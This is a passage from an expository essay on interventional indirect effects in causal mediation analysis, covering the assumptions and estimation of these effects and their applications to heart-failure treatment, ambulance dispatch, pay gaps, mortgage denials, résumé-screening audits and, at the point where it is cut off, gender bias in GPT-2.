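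Choosing the covariates is therefore partly a policy decision. If W includes the distance to the nearest clinic, for example, poor patients are compared with high-income patients who live just as far away, and the shift does not remove poor patients' distance-related disadvantage. Omitting distance from W would extend the shift to that disadvantage, but it may also leave a confounder uncontrolled.

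Read literally, the formula draws each exposed person's mediator at random from the new distribution, so some patients who now receive treatment would lose it. No health service would do that. But keeping everyone's current treatment and treating enough additional patients to reach 60% or 70% would save the same number of lives, as long as treated and untreated patients with the same covariates would respond alike on average.

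### Four assumptions

So far Ψ only summarizes recorded data. Rytgaard and colleagues show that, under four assumptions, it equals the effect of actually shifting the mediator. Here Y^z means the outcome a person would have if someone set the mediator to z.

- A1, no unmeasured confounding of mediator and outcome: Y^z is independent of Z given A and W. Among exposed patients with the same covariates, those who start medication must not differ systematically in their prospects from those who don't.
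- A2, a well-defined intervention: Y^z = Y for anyone whose mediator is already z. A patient whom a new programme persuades to start medication must fare as they would have fared had they started it in the ordinary way.
- A3, support for the mediator: P(Z=z | A=1, W) is above zero for both values of z. At every covariate level in the exposed group, some exposed people must have received treatment and some must not.
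- A4, support for the comparison: P(A=a | W) is above zero for both groups, at every covariate level found among the exposed. Each type of exposed patient needs some unexposed counterparts.

The proof is short. The average outcome after the shift depends on E(Y^z | A=1, W), which covers all exposed people with covariates W, including those whose mediator had a value other than z. Under A1, this equals the average of Y^z among those whose mediator was z. Under A2, their potential outcome Y^z is the outcome on record. A3 and A4 ensure that there are such people to average over.

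This argument does not use Y(0) or any other outcome under a changed exposure, so the dispute over whether race or income can be set does not affect it. A hidden common cause of the exposure and the mediator, or of the exposure and the outcome, does not by itself violate the assumptions.

But having both kinds at once can violate A1. Suppose poor health in youth leads to low income and an early death, while little schooling leads to low income and makes people less likely to start medication. Among people with low incomes, those with more schooling are more likely to have become poor through ill health. They start medication more often and die sooner, so the medication looks less effective than it is. Recording either schooling or early health would solve the problem.

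Rytgaard and colleagues also assume that the mediator follows immediately after the exposure, so that no consequence of the exposure has time to confound the relationship between mediator and outcome. This is reasonable for an ambulance, which a dispatcher sends or withholds within minutes of hearing the symptoms, but much less so for income, which affects people for decades before they develop heart failure.

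W can still include a consequence of the exposure if it comes before the mediator. The IDIE can then still be estimated, unlike the natural indirect effect, but its meaning becomes narrower. If we added kidney disease to W, for instance, we would compare poor patients with rich patients whose kidneys are equally bad, and the effect would leave out any difference in treatment that arises because poverty damages kidneys.

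A1 can't be checked in the data, but researchers can calculate how badly it would have to fail to change their conclusion. Herle, Pickles and colleagues (2023), in *Could interventions on physical activity mitigate genomic liability for obesity?*, did this for an exposure even harder to set than income. They divided British children into fifths by a genetic score that sums up thousands of variants associated with body mass index (BMI). In one cohort of 2,575 children, the top fifth had a BMI 2.69 units higher at age 11 than the bottom fifth. Giving the top fifth the bottom fifth's distribution of physical activity would reduce that gap by an estimated 0.33 units. But the effect would vanish if an unmeasured confounder induced a correlation of only −0.03 between activity and BMI. In a second cohort, the estimated reduction at age 14 was 0.44 out of 3.34 units, and a correlation of −0.11 would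 eliminate it. Diet could easily produce correlations of that size, so the estimates are fragile as well as small.

### Two readings of the same number

Rytgaard and colleagues distinguish two claims about Ψ. The first, which they prove as Lemma 1 from A1 to A4, concerns a policy that shifts the mediator. If the emergency service changed its protocol so that callers without chest pain were as likely to get an ambulance as similar callers with it, the average outcome of the callers without chest pain would change by Ψ. The claim holds regardless of why the two groups' ambulance rates differed.

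The second claim, Lemma 2, attributes the difference in the mediator to the exposure itself. Instead of the distribution actually found among unexposed people, it refers to the distribution that would arise if someone set the exposure to 0. In symbols, with Z^a for the mediator a person would have under exposure a, the two target distributions are

```
Lemma 1:  P(Z = z | A = 0, W)     the mediator found among the unexposed
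Lemma 2:  P(Z^0 = z | W)          the mediator people would have if made unexposed
```

Making them equal takes two more assumptions. A1* requires Z^a to be independent of A given W, which rules out unmeasured common causes of exposure and mediator. A2* requires Z^a = Z for people whose exposure is already a, so "set A to a" has to be well defined. This brings back the problem the method was supposed to avoid. In the ambulance example, the second reading describes what would happen if we could make callers report chest pain.

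A simulation by Rytgaard and colleagues shows how much the two effects can differ. It includes an unrecorded variable U, which is present in about 69% of exposed and 29% of unexposed people and makes the beneficial mediator less likely. The exposure itself has no effect on the mediator. Shifting the mediator's distribution among the exposed to that of the unexposed lowers the risk of death by 4.4 percentage points. Setting the exposure to 0 would leave U, and therefore the mediator, unchanged, so the effect through the mediator is 0.

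In the ambulance example, U might be difficulty describing symptoms over the phone. Callers with this difficulty may fail to mention chest pain and may also be less likely to get an ambulance. One policy would be to teach them to say "chest pain", and another would be to send them an ambulance whether or not they say it.

An analyst could not tell from the simulated records alone which effect to report. Rytgaard and colleagues make the probability of U depend on A in their equations, and they interpret U as a common cause. If U were instead a consequence of the exposure, the same equations would generate the same data, but setting the exposure would change U and the second effect would also be −0.044. To choose between the effects, the analyst has to know whether the exposure causes U. The next section discusses whether the first reading counts as mediation.

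The difference matters for heart failure because making low-income patients as likely to start medication as high-income patients is a goal, and a government has to choose how to reach it. It could make the medicine free, but low-income patients may also start treatment less often because they see a doctor less often or are less willing to take drugs, and free medicine wouldn't change that. The first reading gives the effect of removing all these differences at once.

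Rytgaard and colleagues say that Ψ can be interpreted as the effect of free or cheaper medicine only under the additional assumptions of Lemma 2, but even those don't seem sufficient. If low income also makes people visit the doctor less, then setting income would change both price and visits, while free medicine changes only the price. The two would have the same effect on treatment only if income affected treatment through price alone.

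Trials of particular policies can indicate how much of the ideal shift is achievable. The American College of Cardiology (ACC, 2026) covered a trial that gave patients with heart failure financial support to help them keep taking their medication. The researchers reported better adherence, but the difference in hospital admissions between the groups was not statistically clear. For childhood obesity, Herle and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 14 trials in which physical activity programmes lowered BMI by an average of 0.10 units. They point out that their own estimate of 0.33 units for the top genetic fifth addresses a different question, but it suggests that the usual programme falls short of equalising activity.

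### Averaging over the exposed or over everyone

Earlier work had averaged the effect over the whole population's covariates. *Maternal pre-pregnancy weight status and adolescent eating disorder behaviors* (Micali, Daniel and colleagues, 2018) studied 3,529 girls from a British cohort. The exposure was the mother's weight before pregnancy, compared with normal weight, and the outcome was the daughter's parent-reported score for disordered eating at about 13. The study shifted six mediators together: birth weight, BMI at seven, the yearly rise in BMI after that, early puberty, and two measures of the mother's own eating habits. The covariates were the mother's age, education and psychiatric history, and the parents' social class.

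Written in the notation used here, and with the sign reversed to match Ψ, their indirect effect is

```
whole-population effect =
    E{ Σz E(Y | A=1, Z=z, W) · ( γ(z | A=0, W) − γ(z | A=1, W) ) }
```

The only change is to take the outer average over everyone's covariates. In the worked example, the two rows then have weights of 40% and 60% instead of 70% and 30%, so the effect becomes 0.4 × (−6) + 0.6 × (−1) = −3.0 points.

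The smaller figure, −3.0, is the effect in an imaginary group that has the exposed group's risks and treatment rates but the whole population's covariates. It is easily misread as the change in the whole population's death rate if only the exposed receive more treatment. If half the population were exposed, that change would be a fall of half of 4.5, or 2.25 points. Such a standard population can be useful for comparing several exposed groups, but for a policy that will reach only the exposed, Rytgaard and colleagues are right to prefer the first figure, −4.5.

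In the girls' data, daughters of overweight or obese mothers scored 0.25 standard deviations higher on binge eating and overeating than comparable daughters of normal-weight mothers. The indirect effect through all six mediators was 0.26, so giving the first group the second group's distribution of mediators would remove nearly all of the difference. Nearly all of the indirect effect ran through the girls' growth and puberty, and the mothers' eating habits contributed −0.02. Daughters of underweight mothers scored 0.18 lower, which growth also accounted for. Only 5% of the mothers were underweight, so the estimates for their daughters are imprecise.

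Micali and colleagues acknowledge that no simple intervention satisfies A2, the weakest assumption. Diet, exercise and illness are among the many things that can change how a girl grows, and each could affect her eating differently. To keep the assumption, they have to imagine a complicated intervention that randomly assigns girls to reach a given growth path in one of many ways, without affecting any girl who would have followed that path anyway. The result therefore suggests looking at growth for ways to prevent eating problems, but it can't be used to predict what a particular diet or exercise programme would do.

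Rytgaard and colleagues compared the two averages in a simulation in which a health problem was more common among the exposed and made treatment much more beneficial. The effect was −8.0 points among the exposed and −5.5 in the whole population. The averages differ whenever the people who gain most are unevenly divided between the groups. They would agree if the gain were the same at every covariate level.

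Averaging over the exposed also requires less data. A4 requires unexposed counterparts for every type of exposed person, but it doesn't require exposed counterparts for every type of unexposed person. The whole-population measure does, because it uses the outcomes of exposed people of every type in the population. In another simulation, Rytgaard and colleagues divided the odds of exposure by about 55 for a quarter of the population, leaving very few exposed people in that group. With correctly specified models, the whole-population estimate was off by only about 0.1 points on average because the models could extrapolate to the missing people, but an analyst of real data could not count on accurate extrapolation.

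A third, similar quantity is the natural indirect effect among the exposed, which Stijn Vansteelandt and VanderWeele defined in 2012. It sets the exposure to 0 as well as shifting the mediator. For heart failure, it compares outcomes under two treatment rates among low-income patients, supposing they had high incomes. If medication does more good for people who can also afford decent food and housing, this effect will be larger than the IDIE among the exposed, but no policy on medication would achieve it.

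*Estimating effects of targeted public health interventions* (Møller, Sørensen and colleagues, 2026) applies the two averages to Danish register data on 1,700 patients with heart failure. It estimates what would happen if low-income patients were as likely to start medication as high-income patients. One-year mortality among the low-income patients would fall from 10.3% to 9.3% (95% confidence interval 8.6% to 10.1%). In the total population, it would fall from 6.6% to 6.2% (6.0% to 6.5%). So there would be ten fewer deaths per 1,000 low-income patients, but a health ministry that looked only at the total-population figures would see four fewer per 1,000.

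An older analysis suggests that the average for low-income patients may conceal considerable differences among them. In *The mediating role of effective treatments*, Andersen, Gerds and colleagues (2021) divided 18,308 Danish patients by sex and by whether they lived alone. They estimated that equalising the chance of starting two standard kinds of heart medication would raise the treatment rate among low-income men living alone by 12.4 percentage points and lower their one-year mortality by 1.0 percentage point. They found evidence of such an effect only in these men.

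Dividing the two numbers gives a rough check on A1. If 12.4 more men in every 100 start treatment and one fewer dies, treatment must cut those additional men's one-year mortality by about 8 percentage points on average. That is a large effect for the first year, and some of it may be confounding. Doctors may withhold medication from men who are too frail to tolerate it, and these men are more likely to die for reasons the drugs would not have changed.

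The other assumptions are easier to judge for heart failure. Some low-income patients start medication and some don't, so A3 should hold except in rare combinations of covariates. A4 may be harder to satisfy for patients who are old, alone and have several illnesses, since few of them have high incomes. A2 depends on whether patients who start because of a new policy take the drugs as reliably as those who start now.

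### Estimating the effect

Three quantities must be estimated from the data: the probability of exposure given the covariates, which Rytgaard and colleagues call π; the mediator distribution γ; and the expected outcome Q, given mediator, exposure and covariates. The obvious method is to fit models for Q and γ and put their predictions into the formula. For each exposed person, one predicts the risk with and without treatment and averages the two, weighting them by the unexposed group's treatment rate. Ψ is the mean of these predictions across the exposed group minus that group's observed average outcome, which needs no model.

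This plug-in estimate can be far off if one of the models behind it is wrong. Rytgaard and colleagues left an important covariate out of the model for γ in their first simulation, which had 1,000 people per data set and a true effect of −8.0 points. The plug-in estimate was then off by 10.4 points on average, which made a beneficial shift look harmful.

Targeted minimum loss-based estimation adds a correction step. Ordinary fitting tries to predict well for everyone, but here only one average matters. The method therefore adjusts each model slightly to remove the errors that would bias this average:

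1. Fit initial models for Q, γ and π. These can be flexible machine-learning models.
2. Adjust Q using the exposed people, giving more weight to those whose mediator value is more common among comparable unexposed people. They are the best guide to outcomes after the shift.
3. Adjust γ using the unexposed people, giving more weight to those who resemble the exposed and to those for whom the mediator makes a large difference to the outcome. Then adjust π in a similar way.
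4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the remaining correction is negligible, and put the adjusted models into the formula.

The resulting estimate is doubly robust, meaning it approaches the true value as the sample grows if the model for γ is correct, or if the models for π and Q are both correct. In the simulation with the faulty γ, the correction reduced the average error from 10.4 points to about 0.01. When Rytgaard and colleagues also left the covariate out of the model for Q, neither condition held. The estimate was off by 2.2 points, and the 95% confidence interval contained the true effect in only 54% of the simulated data sets.

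The omitted covariate was in the data, and at least one of the other models used it. An unrecorded confounder is missing from every model, so reweighting cannot adjust for it.

### The ambulance data from Copenhagen

The ambulance example comes from *Hypothetical interventions on emergency ambulance and prehospital acetylsalicylic acid administration* (Møller, Rytgaard and colleagues, 2022), which examined calls to Copenhagen's emergency number and medical helpline between April 2015 and the end of 2018. The study included 5,418 calls about patients whom a hospital diagnosed with a heart attack within 24 hours. In 1,309 of these calls, the main recorded symptom was something other than chest pain, such as breathing problems or dizziness.

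The service sent an emergency ambulance to 90% of the patients with chest pain and 40% of those without. Within 30 days, 3% of the patients with chest pain and 11% of those without had died. Among patients who got an ambulance and could safely take aspirin, the crew gave it to 73% of those with chest pain and 37% of those without. Møller and colleagues asked what would happen to the patients without chest pain if they received ambulances or aspirin as often as comparable patients with chest pain, and what would happen if all of them received ambulances or aspirin. Their covariates included age, sex, education, which number the patient called, and several earlier illnesses.

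| Hypothetical change for patients without chest pain | Change in 30-day mortality (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ambulance as often as with chest pain | +1.5 | −0.6 to +3.6 |
| Ambulance for everyone | +2.1 | −0.7 to +4.8 |
| Aspirin as often as with chest pain | −3.3 | −5.2 to −1.4 |
| Aspirin for everyone | −5.3 | −9.0 to −1.7 |

The first and third rows are IDIEs among the exposed. At face value, sending more ambulances would slightly increase deaths, although the interval includes zero. Møller and colleagues had expected the opposite. They suggest that dispatchers send ambulances to the patients who sound most ill, and that those patients are more likely to die anyway. The records did not show how severe the heart attack was at the time of the call. If that explanation is right, A1 fails, and we can learn little from the estimate about whether ambulances help.

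The aspirin estimates look better but have the same weakness. By these estimates, mortality among the ambulance patients without chest pain would fall from 12.8% to 7.4% if everyone received aspirin. Yet most of these patients would have reached a hospital within about an hour of calling, and Møller and colleagues expected only a modest benefit from giving aspirin before arrival rather than after. They found no clear effect on a combined one-year outcome of death, another heart attack or admission for heart failure.

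They offer an explanation that concerns both A1 and A2. A crew that suspects a heart attack gives aspirin, records an electrocardiogram and may call a cardiologist, which makes prompt hospital treatment more likely. "Received aspirin" in the records therefore indicates a whole course of care, and giving aspirin without that suspicion and the other steps would be a different intervention. Some patients may also have received aspirin because they developed chest pain after the emergency call, so their exposure had changed by the time the crew arrived.

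Support was less of a problem. Of the 1,309 patients without chest pain, 525 got an ambulance and 784 did not, and the comparison group of patients with chest pain was three times as large.

Even with perfect data on severity, the ambulance service could not carry out this shift as defined, because the analysis selects patients by a diagnosis made after the call. The two services logged almost 1.8 million calls about people aged 30 or over in the study period, and Møller and colleagues could link only 6,673 of them to a heart attack. A new dispatch rule would have to cover callers without chest pain in general, most of whom are not having a heart attack. Some would receive aspirin they do not need, and the estimates leave out the risk of bleeding from it.

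## Pay and mortgage gaps: what an indirect effect can say

The Danish studies examine what would happen if a health service changed who gets treated. People who study pay gaps often want to know why the gap exists, and a number that answers the first question is easily mistaken for an answer to theirs. *Targeting Mediating Mechanisms of Social Disparities with an Interventional Effects Framework* (Didden, 2024) separates three questions about the gender pay gap in western Germany. The table shows them for one possible mediator, work experience.

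| Question | Must "set gender" have a meaning? | Where there must be no unmeasured confounding |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism: how much of gender's effect on pay runs through experience? | Yes | Gender and pay, gender and experience, experience and pay (cross-world independence must also hold) |
| Caused gap: how far would the gap that gender causes shrink if women's experience were distributed as it would be if they were men? | Yes | The same three relationships |
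| Observed gap: how far would the recorded gap shrink if women had the experience of comparable men? | No | Experience and pay, among women |

The natural indirect effect is used for the question about mechanism, and the IDIE among the exposed is used for the question about the observed gap. Didden chose the question about the observed gap because "set gender" is as ambiguous as "set race".

The data come from a 2017 household survey and cover 6,182 employed women (A = 1) and 5,742 employed men. Women earned an average of €16.96 an hour and men €21.94. Two of the ten mediators are at least 12 years of education and a university degree. The other eight are a job that requires a degree, long service with the employer, an industry that employs mostly women, a leading position, full-time work, flexible hours, work experience relative to age, and occupational prestige. The covariates are age,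 having a child at home, and having migrated to Germany.

Didden estimated the effects by simulation. Each woman kept her age, education, family and migration background, but the program drew her job characteristics and experience from a model of men of the same age and education, then her wage from a model fitted to women. A woman moved into a leading position therefore earned what women in such positions earn, not what men earn. Two further analyses shifted both sexes to the distribution in the whole sample.

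| Hypothetical change | Reduction in the pay gap | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Women get men's job characteristics and experience | 71.2% | 63.4% to 80.2% |
| Women get men's work experience only | 26.5% | 20.9% to 32.6% |
| Both sexes get the whole sample's distribution of all ten mediators | 85.6% | 69.4% to 104.0% |
| Both sexes get the whole sample's rate of full-time work only | 29.8% | 20.2% to 40.0% |

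These percentages refer to the gap in the logarithm of wages, which averages 2.67 for women and 2.93 for men. That difference means that a typical woman earns about 23% less than a typical man, if "typical" means the geometric mean. After a 71.2% reduction, she would earn about 7% less. (Didden also gives the gap as 8.9%, but this is a percentage of a logarithm and would change if the wages were in cents.)

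The largest figure, 85.6%, is the least attractive as a policy target because about 59% of that reduction comes from lower pay for men. For full-time work, men's lower pay accounts for 90% of the reduction. In the sample, 90% of men and 40% of women work full time, so moving both to the overall rate of 64% would put many men into part-time jobs. Their hourly pay would fall considerably, while women's would barely rise. Didden suggests that employers may see part-time work by a man as a sign of low commitment.

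Assumption A1 from the previous section (no unmeasured confounding of mediator and outcome) is doubtful here. The three covariates leave out things that affect both a person's career and their pay, such as ability. The survey also recorded jobs and wages in the same year, so wages may have affected jobs, for instance if people stay with an employer because it pays well. A2 (a well-defined intervention) is doubtful too, because there are many ways to get more women into full-time work. Didden adds that a shift on this scale could change working conditions for everyone, which the model leaves out.

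Germany's statistical office had also calculated about 71% for the whole country in 2018, in what it called a "cause analysis". It used the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, which fits separate wage regressions for women and men and calculates how much of the gap is associated with differences in their average characteristics. The data and variables differ from Didden's, so the agreement may be a coincidence. Neither result shows that job characteristics cause 71% of the gap.

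### An effect without a mechanism

Miles (2022), in *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects*, explains why an interventional indirect effect may not measure a mechanism. Mediation happens in a person when the exposure changes that person's mediator and this change alters that person's outcome. Miles proposes that any measure of mediation should be zero when this happens in nobody, and calls this the sharp null criterion. The natural indirect effect meets the criterion, but the interventional indirect effect can be nonzero even when nobody's outcome changes in this way.

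Suppose that a population consists of two equally common types, which nobody can tell apart. Call them movers and responders.

| | Movers | Responders |
|---|---|---|
| Mediator if unexposed | 0 | 0 |
| Mediator if exposed | 1 | 0 |
| Outcome if the mediator is 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Outcome if the mediator is 1 | 0 | 1 |

The exposure changes the movers' mediator, but that change doesn't affect their outcome. The responders would benefit from a mediator of 1, but their mediator is never 1, whatever their exposure. The exposure therefore changes no one's outcome through the mediator, so the natural indirect effect is zero.

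For the interventional effect, we draw mediator values at random from each group's pool. The unexposed pool contains only zeros, so everyone's outcome under it is 0. Half of the values in the exposed pool are ones, so a random draw gives a 1 to half of the responders and raises their outcome to 1. Responders are half of the population, so the average outcome is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The interventional effect is 0.25 − 0 = 0.25.

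Better data would not help, because 0.25 is the true value of the quantity. An experimenter who assigned the mediator by lottery to a million people would also find 0.25. The lottery breaks the link between a person's type and their mediator, and in this population that link is why the exposure has no effect.

Yu, Ge and Elwert (2024), in *When Do Natural Mediation Effects Differ from Their Randomized Interventional Analogues*, derive a general formula for the discrepancy. With a randomised exposure and a mediator that is either 0 or 1,

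```
natural − interventional = Cov( Z(1) − Z(0),  Y(1,1) − Y(1,0) )
```

The covariance is between how much the exposure changes a person's mediator and how much the mediator would change that person's outcome. Here no one has both effects, so the covariance is 0 − 0.5 × 0.5 = −0.25. If the people whose mediator changes were also the ones who benefit most from that change, the interventional effect would be too small instead.

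Tyler VanderWeele and Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen argued in 2017 that an interventional effect would occur without a natural effect only in "extremely unusual settings", because this requires two groups that do not overlap at all. That seems right when the natural effect is exactly zero. But Miles proves that even when the exposure affects some people's outcomes through the mediator, all in the same direction, the interventional effect can have the opposite sign. Yu and colleagues found such reversals in simulations with quite simple equations.

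They also propose a partial test. Natural direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect, while interventional ones add up to a version of the total effect in which everyone's mediator is a random draw. Researchers can estimate both totals if they have recorded the confounders. If the totals differ, at least one natural effect must differ from its interventional counterpart. Equal totals don't show that the effects match, because the differences can cancel. Yu and colleagues tried the test on a US experiment that gave housing vouchers to families in poor neighbourhoods, with neighbourhood poverty and the number of moves as mediators and mental health as the outcome. The ordinary total effect was 0.084 and the random-draw version was 0.002. They call the estimates illustrative, and one of the confidence intervals they print for the difference does not contain the estimate, so I would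 not rely on the exact numbers.

Nguyen and colleagues also give the usual reply, that these effects are meant to predict what a shift would achieve. Park, Qin and Lee (2020), in *Estimation and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Decomposition in Health Disparity Research*, argue the same for health gaps, where one might want to give Black women as a group the level of discrimination that White men face. Miles accepts that the effect can be interpreted this way, as a comparison of two hypothetical interventions.

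A variant of the example shows what the reply gets right. Suppose half of all heart patients are movers, who start medication only if they have a high income and get no benefit from it. The other half are responders, who do not start at any income but would be saved by the drug. Low income then causes no deaths by keeping patients off the drug. But half of the high-income patients take the drug and no low-income patients do, and giving it to half of the low-income patients by lottery would save a quarter of all low-income patients. If chance also put a few low-income patients of both types on the drug, all four of Rytgaard and colleagues' assumptions would hold, and their method would find an effect close to this.

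So the estimate is correct for a programme that reaches both types equally. Raising patients' incomes would put only the movers on the drug and save nobody. A programme that treated the same number of patients but reached only responders would save half. A forecast for a real policy therefore depends on whom the policy reaches, which cannot be inferred from the size of the shift. Didden's 71.2% is such a forecast for women's pay. Calling it the share of the gap that "runs through" job characteristics would require the further assumptions needed to answer the mechanism question.

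### Mortgage denials in New York

*Decomposing Discrimination* (Rajamanickam, 2026) does draw conclusions about mechanism. It uses 89,465 applications for home loans in New York State in 2022, 6,744 from Black applicants (A = 1) and the rest from White applicants. Lenders denied 17.0% of the Black applicants and 9.5% of the White applicants. The mediators are the applicant's debt-to-income ratio, income and credit score, and the loan-to-value ratio. The covariates include the neighbourhood's median income and minority share.

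From a subsample of 30,000 applications, Rajamanickam estimates a total gap of 7.9 percentage points. The interventional indirect effect through the four financial mediators is 6.1 points, or about 77% of the gap. The direct effect is the remaining 1.9 points (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 3.6), which Rajamanickam describes as a conservative lower bound on direct discrimination.

The subtitle refers to "AI-driven credit decisions", but the outcome is what lenders did with each application. Nothing in the analysis separates decisions by software from decisions by loan officers, so the 77% does not describe any AI system. (A later section covers mortgage decisions that language models make.)

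The credit scores are a more serious problem, because the public data do not contain them. Rajamanickam infers a score from the interest rate if the lender approved the loan, and from the lender's stated reason if it refused. The supposed mediator is therefore partly a consequence of the outcome. An applicant denied for poor credit gets a low score because of the denial, and the low score then appears to explain the denial. Similarly, if a lender charges Black borrowers higher interest rates than equally creditworthy White borrowers, the method treats the overcharge as weaker credit.

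Rajamanickam treats these errors as random noise, which would make the indirect effect look smaller than it is. But errors that depend on the outcome can also make it look larger. Leaving out real differences in credit history makes it look smaller, because part of the indirect effect is then counted as direct. It is unclear whether the estimated indirect effect is too large or too small overall.

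Assumption A1 fails by the study's own account. Its causal diagram includes unrecorded factors, such as inherited wealth, that affect both an applicant's finances and the lender's decision. An applicant with family money may have less debt and may also reassure the lender in other ways, so a simple comparison credits the low debt with the whole difference in denials. The study says that its method permits such factors, because it assumes only that race is unconfounded with the mediators and the outcome. Its proof, however, relies on this step:

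```
E[ Y(a, z) | W ]  =  E[ Y | A = a, Z = z, W ]
```

The left side is the denial rate if someone set every applicant's finances to z. The right side is the denial rate among applicants whose finances were already z. The two rates are equal only if those applicants are typical of others with the same race and covariates, as A1 requires.

The "lower bound" on discrimination does not follow either, because it requires the interventional direct effect to be no larger than the natural one. In Yu, Ge and Elwert's analysis, the difference between those effects is another covariance, which can be positive or negative even if worse finances never help an applicant. The results support only the descriptive claim that Black applicants had weaker recorded finances and that applicants with weaker recorded finances were more often unsuccessful.

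### How strong would a confounder have to be?

Herle and colleagues used correlations to express how strong a confounder would have to be to overturn their result on childhood obesity. Rajamanickam uses the E-value, which VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced in 2017:

```
E-value = RR + √( RR × (RR − 1) )
```

RR is the effect as a ratio of risks. Adding 1.9 points to the White denial rate of 9.5% multiplies it by about 1.2, which gives the reported E-value of 1.68. An unmeasured confounder could explain away the direct effect only if it were associated with both race and denial by a risk ratio of at least 1.68 each. Poor credit history might well be associated that strongly with both. By the study's own standard, E-values well above 2 are robust. At the lower end of the confidence interval, where the effect is 0.1 points, the E-value is only about 1.1.

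This E-value also concerns only the direct effect. The 77% depends on the relationship between finances and denial, and the study reports no sensitivity analysis for that relationship.

Park, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Sensitivity analysis for causal decomposition analysis*, developed one for exactly this kind of estimate. Their example is the gap in heart health between Black women and White men, with education as the mediator. In the simplest linear model,

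```
reduction in the gap = (group difference in education) × (effect of education on health)
```

A hidden confounder, such as experience of discrimination, distorts the second factor. Its strength is measured by how much it explains of the variation in education and in health that remains after accounting for what the researchers measured. Each share is an R². The robustness value is the share that a confounder would have to explain, equally for education and health, to change the conclusion.

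Suppose that education explains 4% of the remaining variation in health. The formula of Carlos Cinelli and Chad Hazlett, on which Park and colleagues build, then implies that a confounder would have to explain about 18% of the remaining variation in both education and health to reduce the estimate to zero. If researchers can argue that no omitted factor explains more than 5% of the remaining variation in either, the estimate is off by at most about a quarter. They still need a reason to believe the 5%, and they could start by comparing it with how much the strongest measured covariate explains. Such a calculation would not help with the mortgage estimate, because inferring a mediator from the outcome is a different problem from missing a confounder.

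### Which differences are legitimate?

*Meaningful causal decompositions in health equity research* (Jackson, 2019) assigns covariates separate roles. This offers a way out of the previous section's dilemma, in which a covariate such as distance to the nearest clinic may be both a confounder and a disadvantage that a policy should remove.

Jackson's example is a health system in which Black patients' high blood pressure is less often under control than White patients'. The mediator is whether a doctor intensifies treatment at the first visit. Jackson sorts the covariates by whether a difference between the groups that arises from them is acceptable, or "allowable":

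- Age and sex are allowable in measuring the gap, and doctors may also take them into account in the hypothetical intervention.
- Diabetes and initial blood pressure are allowable only in the intervention, because good treatment depends on them.
- Education and private insurance are not allowable in either. The analysis uses them only to control confounding.

Black patients then receive treatment as often as White patients of the same age, sex and medical condition, whatever their insurance. In symbols, with V for the allowable covariates and N for the others, their average outcome at each value of V is

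```
Σ  E(Y | A=1, Z=z, V, N) · P(z | A=0, V) · P(N | A=1, V)
```

where the sum runs over z and N. N appears in the prediction of the outcome, which removes the confounding, but not in the distribution from which the new treatment comes.

A hypothetical example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that doctors intensify treatment for 50% of insured and 20% of uninsured patients, regardless of race, and that 20% of White and 60% of Black patients are uninsured. The overall treatment rates are 44% and 32%. With the same records and doctors, the effect depends on whether insurance is allowable. If it is, there is no difference to remove and the effect is zero. If it is not, Black patients' treatment rate rises by 12 points. If treatment lowers everyone's risk of uncontrolled blood pressure by 25 points, Black patients' risk would then fall by 3 points.

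Jackson points out that this choice is implicit in standard methods. Estimators of natural effects usually treat every covariate as allowable, while the ordinary Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition treats none as allowable. The IDIE formula has a single W, so it also treats every covariate as allowable. Didden made the choice explicitly, matching women to men of the same age and education but not the same family situation. Matching on children as well would have given mothers the careers of fathers rather than those of men in general.

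There is no general rule for sorting covariates. Nobody can change a patient's age, which may be a reason to allow for it, but Jackson notes that a health system can still respond to patients' ages. The purpose of the measure matters too. If a regulator ranks clinics without allowing for earlier illnesses, clinics that serve sicker patients look worse and may start to avoid them.

Under US employment law, an employer can defend a disparity by showing that it arises from job-related criteria. *PopResume* (Yu, Park and Moon, 2026) bases an audit of résumé screening on this rule. It uses 60,884 résumés for five occupations, generated from US population statistics so that education, experience, names and home states vary with gender and race roughly as they do among real workers. Language models and vision-language models score each résumé from 0 to 100. The audit divides the indirect effect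 of gender or race into a "business necessity" path through education and experience and a "redlining" path through name and address.

The direct and indirect effects were both clear in 53 of the 120 combinations of model, occupation, résumé format and attribute. In six, they cancelled out, so the total effect was near zero and the model would have looked fair in a simple comparison of scores.

The direct effects are harder to interpret. Yu, Park and Moon found them in 49 of the 80 combinations in which the résumé did not state the applicant's gender or race and had no photo. They conclude that models infer the attribute from details such as names and use it directly. But a model that reads only the résumé can respond to gender only through something on the résumé, and a response to the name belongs to the redlining path by the audit's definition. The direct effects more likely arise because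 the recorded mediators describe the text too coarsely, since the analysis merges categories of variables with many values. The data also provide little support for some comparisons, because few men have typically female first names.

Even with perfect estimates, someone would have to decide which path each variable belongs to. Yu, Park and Moon acknowledge that this is a normative decision, which may vary between countries and industries. They count work experience as a legitimate qualification, so their audit would treat lower scores for women with shorter careers as potentially defensible. In Didden's data, equalising women's work experience with men's would narrow the pay gap more than equalising any other single mediator. Didden links women's shorter careers to time spent caring for their families. A court might accept the difference in experience as a defence while a government tried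 to remove it.

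## Gender bias in GPT-2: mediation when activations can be set

The researchers in the pay and mortgage studies compared people whose mediators (their jobs or debts) already differed, and had to assume that those people were otherwise alike. With a language model, an experimenter can change the mediator directly by overwriting an activation during a run. Researchers had edited neurons before, but in 2020 Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues treated such edits as mediation analysis in *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis*, applying Pearl's definitions of direct and indirect effects. Mueller and colleagues credit them with popularizing causal methods among people who study the inside of models.

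Vig and colleagues studied GPT-2, a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2019. They gave it prompts such as "The nurse said that" and recorded the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word. Then they replaced "nurse" with "man" and ran the model again. For stereotypically male occupations they used "woman". The exposure is this word, with A = 0 for the occupation and A = 1 for the gendered word. (The edit removes the occupation as well as adding a gender, so it is a compound treatment in the sense described earlier.) The covariates are the rest of the sentence, which stays the same, and the mediator is one or more neurons at the position of the edited word. The outcome is

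```
Y = probability of the anti-stereotypical pronoun / probability of the stereotypical one
```

After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of about 0.03 and "she" about 0.22, so Y was about 0.14. After "The man said that", Y was about 13.1. Vig and colleagues express effects as proportional changes:

```
total effect    = E[ Y(1, Z(1)) / Y(0, Z(0)) ] − 1
direct effect   = E[ Y(1, Z(0)) / Y(0, Z(0)) ] − 1
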